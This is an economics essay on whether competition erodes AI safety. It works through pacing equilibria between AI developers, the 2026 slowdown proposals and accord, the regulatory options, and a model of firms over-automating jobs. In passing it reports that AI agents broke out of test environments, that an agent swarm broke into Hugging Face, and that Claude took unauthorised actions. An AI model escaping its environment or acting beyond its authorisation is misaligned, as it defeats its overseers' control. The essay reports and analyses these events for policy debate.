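| **English hospitals after 2006** | Patients had more information | Quality, at fixed prices | Patients | Fewer heart attack deaths, more readmissions after hip and knee surgery |
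| **US nuclear plants** | Electricity is the same from any plant | Output at market prices | Owners for shutdowns, the public for a catastrophe | No worse, possibly better |
| **US airlines** | Passengers heard about crashes but could not judge maintenance | Fares and routes | Passengers, crews and the airlines | No visible decline |

AI customers can compare models on price, speed and ability, but they cannot easily tell how well a model would resist a criminal's requests or how it behaves when nobody is checking. In this respect they most resemble the health authorities of the 1990s, which suggests that competition will lower safety. Better public information might help, as it may have done in English hospitals after 2006, but it would not be enough if being first still brought most of the reward. Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone could look up the quality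 of a structure.

The most reassuring results come from markets without such a race. A nuclear plant loses nothing when another plant restarts a week earlier, and a hospital that improves slowly can still win patients back. These results apply fairly well to AI if latecomers can catch up as easily, but the protein study is the better guide if an early lead lasts.

Competition should push developers to provide the kinds of safety that protect the customer. But protection against misuse can reduce a developer's sales, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones too. Some customers will prefer a developer whose models refuse less, as some New York drivers prefer a lenient garage. The new garages' behaviour is also a reason to watch the AI companies that trail the leaders, since they have fewer customers to lose and received the lowest safety grades in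 December 2025.

AI developers also resemble the 1990s hospitals in that they set their own prices and have been cutting them. This is only weak evidence that competition will lower AI safety, because much else changed between the two hospital reforms. The hip and knee results suggest looking at profit margins instead. A developer gains from attracting customers through safety only if those customers pay more than they cost to serve. OpenAI's overall losses do not show whether it loses money on serving customers, because it also spends heavily on research and on training new models.

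Who bears the harm depends on its size. A developer loses customers if its model keeps making mistakes, just as a reactor's owner loses money during a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent everyday errors. It has less reason to prevent catastrophes. Hausman warns that limited liability leaves even nuclear companies with too little incentive to prevent a disaster, and AI developers are in a similar position. A good record on everyday errors wouldn't be much reassurance either. Counting minor events at a reactor is a useful way to judge its safety if careful maintenance prevents both small faults and large ones. But an AI model that rarely makes mistakes for its customers may be just as reliable when a hacker uses it.

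Current inspection arrangements suggest that competition will lower AI safety for now. Hausman thinks the nuclear result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. The airlines had the FAA, though the 737 MAX later showed how much that agency had come to rely on Boeing's own employees. AI developers still do much of their own safety testing and judge the results themselves. Outside evaluators would help only if they could be strict without losing business. In New York, private inspection businesses competed for the drivers whose cars they tested. If AI developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators might compete in the same way. Some American states avoid the problem by testing cars at government stations.

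The last condition, how close a company is to failure, differs between developers. Anthropic has ample cash and a valuable business to lose, so by Keeley's argument it should be careful. OpenAI's heavy losses leave it more dependent on investors, and smaller developers may be weaker still. Rose's study of airlines suggests watching these weaker companies most closely, and Hausman adds that the owner of a reactor about to close might skip repairs. But Keeley's argument applies even to a rich developer only if caution protects its business. A bank with little competition could keep its profits by lending carefully, whereas a careful AI developer might lose customers to a faster rival, in which case having a valuable business to protect would give it a reason to hurry.

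## Whether rival developers can slow down together

A careful developer loses customers to a faster rival only while the rival keeps going, so if all the leading companies slowed down together, none would have to give up its place. In the two-firm example, a promise to slow down was unreliable because each firm gained by breaking it. But those firms chose only once, without seeing each other's choice, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when the ability to watch and respond is enough to make two profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention.

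### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster at any moment never falls, and usually rises, as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

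A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *b*. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at *a* − *b*. If both stay exactly on the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), but no disaster can happen. Future profits also lose value at the discount rate *r*. A stream of profit whose value shrinks at rate *k* is worth 1/*k* times its current level, so for each unit of today's profit,

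pacing is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

racing is worth 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + effective hazard).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, changing one. Pacing pays both firms at least as well as racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from speed 1 to speed *g*.

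One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½ and an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing 1/2.9, or 0.345. The hazard is above the cutoff of 0.5, and both firms would earn about 16% more by pacing.

Pacing can last in this model because if one firm breaks away, its rival sees the move and races after it. The firm that broke away then earns the racing payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.4. The higher payoff from pacing would not make it an equilibrium on its own. In the earlier example, two careful firms also earned more than two fast ones, but both still went fast.

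Racing is also an equilibrium. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone gets no such gain, so it loses the full (1 − *g*)*a*. A leader therefore gains by slowing down against a rival that always races only if the effective hazard is above that amount. In the example, the firm would lose 1 to avoid a hazard of only 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm slightly ahead earns 0.340 if it keeps to the threshold until its rival catches up and then races again, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have earned by racing throughout.

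| Effective hazard | Value in the example | Racing is worth | Pacing is worth | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)** | 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Only racing |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | Both |
| **Above (1 − *g*)*a*** | 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Only pacing |

Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public promise or a visible first step by the leader could move both firms from racing to pacing, even without a penalty for breaking the promise. Below the lower cutoff, no promise would last, because both firms earn more by racing. The model counts only the firms' lost profits, so a hazard low enough for them to accept could still be intolerable to everyone else.

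Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the firms are more patient or the danger is greater. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and they would remain in danger until it did.

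Nobody has measured these quantities for the AI industry. The model is also limited to two firms that both know exactly where the threshold is, and in it a pause does not speed up safety research. Real developers could move researchers to safety work during a pause.

### Models that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond only to progress it knows about, and AI developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm that races in secret gains a lead that its rival can never close.

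Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever deployed capabilities are above the threshold, with the other numbers unchanged. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. With a lag of 0.25, their formula makes secret racing worth 0.377, which is still less than the 0.4 from pacing. With a lag of 1 it is worth 0.410. Pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds about 0.61, even though both firms would still earn more if both paced. (Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag.)

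Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by working inside the companies. This works only if the evaluators are allowed to tell others what they learn. The dispute over what Tomek Korbak told METR suggests that a company and its staff can disagree about what even the evaluator may be told.

### The proposals of September 2026

Calls for a joint slowdown had begun in the summer. In June Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years, and asked the major developers to slow down or pause. After several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that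 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with a plan in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that broke into Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

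Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, slowing down is worthwhile only if the safety threshold rises in the meantime, and Amodei believes it now would.

His plan has three steps:

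1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

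Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea within hours, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The endorsements required little sacrifice, because a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race until they do. Fortune had already observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave.

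### The White House accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Amodei, Musk for xAI, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The two-page document commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to four layers of controls and audits:

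1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
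4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord includes the line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Until then, a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

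Gan expects no slowdown from the accord because none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release models. The accord also does little about hidden progress. The outside auditor examines a company's controls and reports to a committee of that company's board, so rivals learn nothing from the audit about what the company has built. The accord could still improve safety at a company that would otherwise have had weaker controls.

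### Releases and delays after the accord

Developers kept releasing new models in October and November. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October and had added a cheaper model by 9 November. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, about two months after it released the first Astra. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis said it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks and ranked it behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

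These releases did not break any promise, because the accord does not limit releases and Amodei's September plan left such limits to later agreements. Releases are also an imperfect measure of the pace of development, since some new models are cheaper rather than more capable, and a pause in training may not affect releases until months later. But if the industry had already begun to slow down, Google would probably not have made four releases in seven weeks.

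The clearest signs of restraint came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders later said its September training pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its own training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) stresses that neither company was stopping altogether.

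Anthropic announced further measures on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. They include:

- **A waiting period.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. The company can still use it for safety and security work.
- **A later start.** Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and says that no incident prompted the delay.
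- **A pause in releases.** The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting misuse.
- **Staff.** Dozens of technical employees had already moved from capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could withdraw them, as it did in February with its general promise to pause. He recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more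 generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days could add 12 to 18 months.

The later start is harder to dismiss. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also resembles the first move in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader holds back while its rival catches up. Its benefit depends on what the rival does after catching up. If the rival races past, Anthropic will have given up its lead for a short period of lower risk.

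Amodei also expects competition to lead other companies to follow Anthropic's example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. He concedes that the example is most effective if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company could set the same example from second place.

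### A limit that every company can measure

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level until researchers can monitor AI behaviour better. Altman supported the idea, and eight days later he wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

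Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies usually report its logarithm. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects models to gain further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Bloomberg.

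Perplexity is an attractive measure because it tracks general ability and does not require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. But companies' scores are not comparable. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more of them. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a fixed limit than they are (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI also measures its models on private code that no rival can see.

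Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that companies could get around a limit on perplexity by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The limit would restrict only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same log-perplexity, about 0.904. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, and the difference arose after the first stage. Kaplan warned that relying more on reinforcement learning might be more dangerous.

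Both objections apply to perplexity used alone, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. Companies could score every model on the same confidential text, adjust for token length and add tests of the finished model. An outside evaluator would have to run these tests, because each company would gain from reporting a score below the limit. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post discusses evaluators inside the companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier.

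### Objections to pacing

Some critics think the leading companies want to protect their position. The investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting developers with low revenue or small training budgets (Fortune, 2026).

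An exemption protects a company that is far behind, but not one about to challenge the leaders, for which the form of the limit matters more. A ceiling on capability lets that company catch up while the leaders wait below the ceiling, whereas a waiting period that applies equally to everyone preserves the existing gaps. The critics' worry is therefore more serious for Amodei's waiting period than for Pachocki's ceiling, although a ceiling would still stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders.

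Competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, because companies that agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and they settled the case. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied in September that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of measures a company takes alone, but a joint agreement on when to train or release models carries much more legal risk. A statute that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem, because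 the companies would not need to make an agreement.

An American agreement would not bind foreign developers. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. Six waiting periods of 60 to 90 days could use up all of it if each delayed progress by its full length. The real loss would be smaller because companies could continue their research with older models.

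Amodei answers this objection by proposing to slow China's developers as well, by tightening controls on exports of advanced chips while seeking agreements. He thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, joint testing before release would be harder, and a shared limit on the speed of development would be hardest. Shortly after the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei still credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The objection is strong against long delays without Chinese participation, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks.

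Others distrust the companies making the proposals. Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Warnings about a product's power can also serve as advertising. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives little sign that investors expected the delay to do the company much harm.

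Pacing can be a good idea even if the motive is selfish. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down purely to protect their profits. But a selfish motive is a reason for outsiders to rely on promises they can check. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The report gives outsiders some evidence about the company's pace beyond the company's own statements.

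### Rules that bind everyone

In the two-firm example, a developer skipped its tests when the sales from being first (*L*) plus the cost of testing (*t*) exceeded the expected cost of its own accident (*h*). Laws can change different parts of this calculation.

| Route | Effect on the incentive | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Customers and regulators can see carelessness, which makes it more expensive | A company can disclose a danger and carry on |
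| **Mandatory testing** | No company can save *t* or get ahead by skipping tests | Companies can still race to the next model |
| **Liability** | A harmful accident costs the developer more, raising *h* | The largest damages exceed what any company can pay |
| **Speed limit** | Hurrying wins less time, lowering *L* | Regulators must measure progress, including inside the company |

Disclosure has advanced furthest in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which partly reveals hidden progress. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At an annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in that amount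 in about ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test them, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% would be about $1.5 billion, enough to affect a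 decision about testing. But the Act does not limit how fast developers may improve their models.

Amodei wants American legislation that combines testing with a speed limit. His November proposal, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, has five parts:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
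2. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in some banks.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A developer whose model reached a capability threshold could not continue training or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

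Amodei also argues that developers who obey the new rules should still face lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care, but that lawsuits alone are not enough. Courts can penalise carelessness of a kind nobody foresaw, which a safety test would miss because it covers only the dangers its designers thought of. But courts act after the harm, and a regulator with the power to block training could act before it.

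The waiting period and the capability thresholds address the incentive that does the most damage in the race models, but they would also be the hardest parts to write into law. Regulators would have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable", and inspectors would have to detect whether researchers were using it to improve its successor. Kaplan's objection to perplexity applies here too, because limiting one training method may just shift effort to another. The speed limit therefore depends on the evaluators inside the companies, since without them a company could ignore the waiting period and nobody outside would know.

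If the danger to developers' own profits is high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, a law might need only to start the slowdown and make each company's progress visible. If the danger is lower, companies would still have a reason to evade the law and would comply only under strong enforcement. Using Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs to determine which case applies requires estimates of the hazard and of how much being ahead is worth.

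凤凰网 reports that the Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections may lead Congress to take up AI safety rules again. Trump still opposes broad limits on AI development. Congress has debated whether federal law should override state laws such as SB 53. Amodei says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, because replacing stricter state laws with a weak national standard would reduce the pressure on developers.

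## Whether competition makes firms automate too much

Slowing AI developers would delay new models, but competition would still push other companies to replace staff with the models they already have. Suppose handling a claim costs an insurer $100 with human staff and $60 with AI. If the insurer automates, it can cut its prices, win customers from a rival that has not automated and still earn more per claim. The rival must then automate too or lose business. As more insurers automate, competition forces them to pass most of the saving on to customers.

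Economists usually regard this as ordinary progress. The rival gains what the slower insurer loses, customers pay less, and if the former claims handlers find equally good jobs, the economy produces more with the same people. But if they stay out of work or take much lower pay, they buy less from other companies. If enough companies lay off staff at once, all of them may lose more in sales than they save in wages.

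### Seven firms and their workers' spending

Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University model this possibility in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). A number of identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. The result depends on four quantities:

- *s* is the saving per task, which is the wage minus the cost of AI.
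- *ℓ* is the lost demand per task, or the spending that disappears from the sector when a worker loses the task. It equals the wage, times the share of lost income that nothing replaces, times the share of income that workers spend in the sector.
- *k* sets the integration cost. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *kα*.
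- *N* is the number of firms.

In the basic version, a task yields the same output whether a person or an AI does it. All firms therefore produce the same amount and receive equal shares of what customers spend. When one firm automates another task, spending in the sector falls by *ℓ*, but the firm's own sales fall by only *ℓ*/*N*. It keeps automating until the saving, less its own lost sales, just covers the integration cost:

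*s* − *ℓ*/*N* = *kα*, so each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

*s* − *ℓ* = *kα*, so the best share for them jointly is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two shares is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. A calculated share below 0 means no automation, and one above 1 means full automation. Over-automation is automation beyond the jointly best share. Here it results from a demand externality, the sales that other firms lose when one firm lays off workers who were also customers.

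Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so the saving *s* is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of what they lose, so the lost spending *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With *k* = 1 and seven firms, each firm takes into account only its own seventh of that loss, or 0.05, and automates 65% of its tasks. The best share for the firms jointly is 35%.

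If every firm automates a share *α*, its profit per task rises above the no-automation level by (*s* − *ℓ*)*α* − *kα*²/2. This gain is 0.016 at 65% and 0.061 at 35%. At 65%, the firms still gain from AI, but almost three quarters less than they could have.

Knowing this does not help the firms, because each firm's best share is 65% whatever the others do. This makes 65% a dominant strategy, as skipping tests was in the example of the two AI developers. If all seven agreed on 35% and one secretly went to 65%, its gain would rise from 0.061 to 0.106, while each of the others' gains would fall to 0.046. If the other six were already at 65%, a firm that stayed at 35% would end up 0.029 below the no-automation level.

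In a harsher case, firms would be better off with no AI at all. Suppose integration costs nothing and AI costs 0.7, saving only 0.3 per task. Each firm still automates everything, because that saving exceeds its own lost sales of 0.05 per task. But when all firms do so, each loses 0.35 in sales per task, 0.05 more than it saves. If AI cost 0.3 instead, firms would also automate everything, but that would be their best joint choice, because the saving of 0.7 exceeds the lost sales. Competition to automate hurts firms most when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

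"Jointly best" means best for the owners. Workers' income per task, including any income that replaces lost wages, falls from 1 to 0.755 when firms automate 35% of tasks and to 0.545 when they automate 65%. Anyone who valued workers' income as well as profit would want firms to automate less than 35% of tasks.

### Fewer firms, better jobs and better AI

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales that its automation causes, so it automates the jointly best share of work. Adding firms makes excessive automation worse, though the first few cause most of the damage.

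| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit per task above the no-automation level | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| **2** | 53% | 0.046 | 0.633 |
| **7** | 65% | 0.016 | 0.545 |
| **100** | 70% | 0.001 | 0.512 |

This is an odd argument for monopoly. The usual objection to monopolists is that they produce less and charge more, but the basic model rules that out by assuming fixed output.

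The number of firms may depend on AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, find that American industries that advertised more AI jobs became more concentrated between 2010 and 2018, but that the link almost vanished between 2019 and 2025. In their model, large firms adopt AI first and gain market share, then smaller ones catch up. The turning point comes when about 15% of firms use AI, and they put the current American figure at about 18%. If they are right, industries will become less concentrated, which would widen the gap in the layoff-trap model. The effect would be small in an industry that already has several firms, since going from seven to fourteen raises the automated share only from 65% to 67.5%. Firooz and colleagues also reach the opposite conclusion about policy, finding in their draft that a subsidy of about 3% of the revenue of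 firms that use AI maximises welfare. The two results do not contradict each other, because the distortions in their model come from market power and not from lost wages, but the policy conclusion depends heavily on which distortion is modelled.

The effect also reverses, so that firms automate too little, if workers who lose their jobs find better-paid ones. Suppose they earn 20% more than before. Each automated task then adds 0.1 to spending in the sector, but the firm that automates it gets only a seventh of that. The seven firms would automate 71% of tasks, when 80% would be best for them jointly. If workers earn the same as before, the firms automate 70% of tasks, which is also the best share for them jointly.

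Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* acknowledges that the result depends on lower pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give two reasons to expect it. Studies of earlier layoffs found large, lasting losses of earnings, and AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them. The second reason is a conjecture about the technology. The first is good evidence about the people who lost their jobs, but the model's result depends on the income of all workers. If automation makes an industry's products cheaper and other industries hire as a result, total wages can rise even while the people laid off earn less for years.

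When AI produces more per task than a person, a firm can take sales from its rivals by automating. This widens the gap between the share of tasks that firms choose to automate and the share that would be best for them jointly. Cheaper AI doesn't widen the gap, because it raises both shares by the same amount. Suppose that AI produces 10% more than a person, that each firm has one unit of tasks, and that customers from outside the sector spend 10. The seven firms would then automate 78% of their tasks instead of 65%. The jointly best share stays at 35%, because when all the firms expand together, none gains market share and the price of their product falls. This version of the model is the closest to the everyday idea of firms automating to keep up with each other. In the basic version, no firm can take customers from another, and "competition" only means that many firms share the lost sales.

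### Six policies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six ways of dealing with over-automation. The table applies their formulas to the seven-firm example.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Jointly best share |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 65% | 35% |
| **Universal basic income** | 65% | 35% |
| **Tax on profits** | 65% | 35% |
| **Retraining that raises replaced income from 30% to 60%** | 67% | 50% |
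| **Workers receive half of all profits** | 64% | 35% |
| **Four of the seven firms agree to hold back** | 50% for those four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
| **Tax of 0.30 per automated task** | 35% | 35% |

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with or without a job. It increases spending, but a laid-off worker still loses the same wage, so *ℓ* does not change and neither does the firm's decision. It may make the problem slightly worse by raising profits and attracting new firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that they are not judging every kind of basic income.

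Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this caveat should have been the headline. He objects that the model treats the payment as a constant that cannot affect behaviour, so the payment fails by assumption. In his view, people with a secure income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a good job, all of which would replace more of their lost wages and so reduce *ℓ*.

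He is right about the assumption, but whether a basic income would have that effect is an empirical question. It could also lead some people to work less. Santens cites research by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu on Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. They found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. This eases the worry that people would give up work, but it doesn't show that the dividend helps laid-off workers find better jobs.

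A tax on profits also fails, because it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. A firm taxed at 30% keeps 70% of its profit whatever it chooses.

Retraining reduces over-automation by making layoffs less harmful to other firms, although it slightly increases total automation. If it restored workers' full income, both shares would be 70% and the externality would disappear. This gives some support to another of Santens's arguments, that the harm comes from tying people's income to their jobs and not from automation itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider retraining only a partial remedy because they doubt it would restore all of that income.

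Giving workers a share of the profits returns some of the money to customers, so each firm bears a little more of the damage it does. But even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61% of tasks, because workers would spend only half of that money in the sector. A firm also wouldn't introduce profit-sharing by itself, because its workers would spend 50 cents of each dollar in the sector and the firm would get back only about 7 cents.

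Bargaining faces two obstacles. A firm's own workers can demand severance pay, which makes layoffs less attractive and preserves some spending, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which take no part in that bargaining. The firms could bargain with each other, and if all seven kept to an agreement they would reach 35%, but each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh found that two AI developers could keep such an agreement if each could see the other's progress and respond. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for adopters, because there are many of them, they cannot easily observe how much of a rival's work is automated, and a rival that has already rebuilt its business around AI will not undo that as a punishment. These doubts are plausible, but they are not results of the model, in which firms choose only once.

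The tax per automated task works because it charges each firm for the sales it takes from the others. The charge is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.30 in the example. Economists call a tax that equals the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A government could lower the tax as more displaced workers found good jobs, but would have to raise it to about 0.45 if AI produced 10% more than a person.

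Over-automation harms both workers and owners, but the tax helps owners only if they get part of the revenue back. Each firm would pay 0.105 per task, leaving its profit 0.044 below the no-automation level, whereas without the tax it would be 0.016 above. If the government refunded all the revenue to firms in equal amounts, each would be 0.061 above that level, the best it can do. If the government instead divided the money equally among workers, who would spend half of it in the sector, each firm would be about 0.009 above, still less than without the tax.

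The government would also have to measure automation, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and companies might move the work abroad. A firm that has used software for decades would be hard to classify, and the model includes no rule for what counts as automation.

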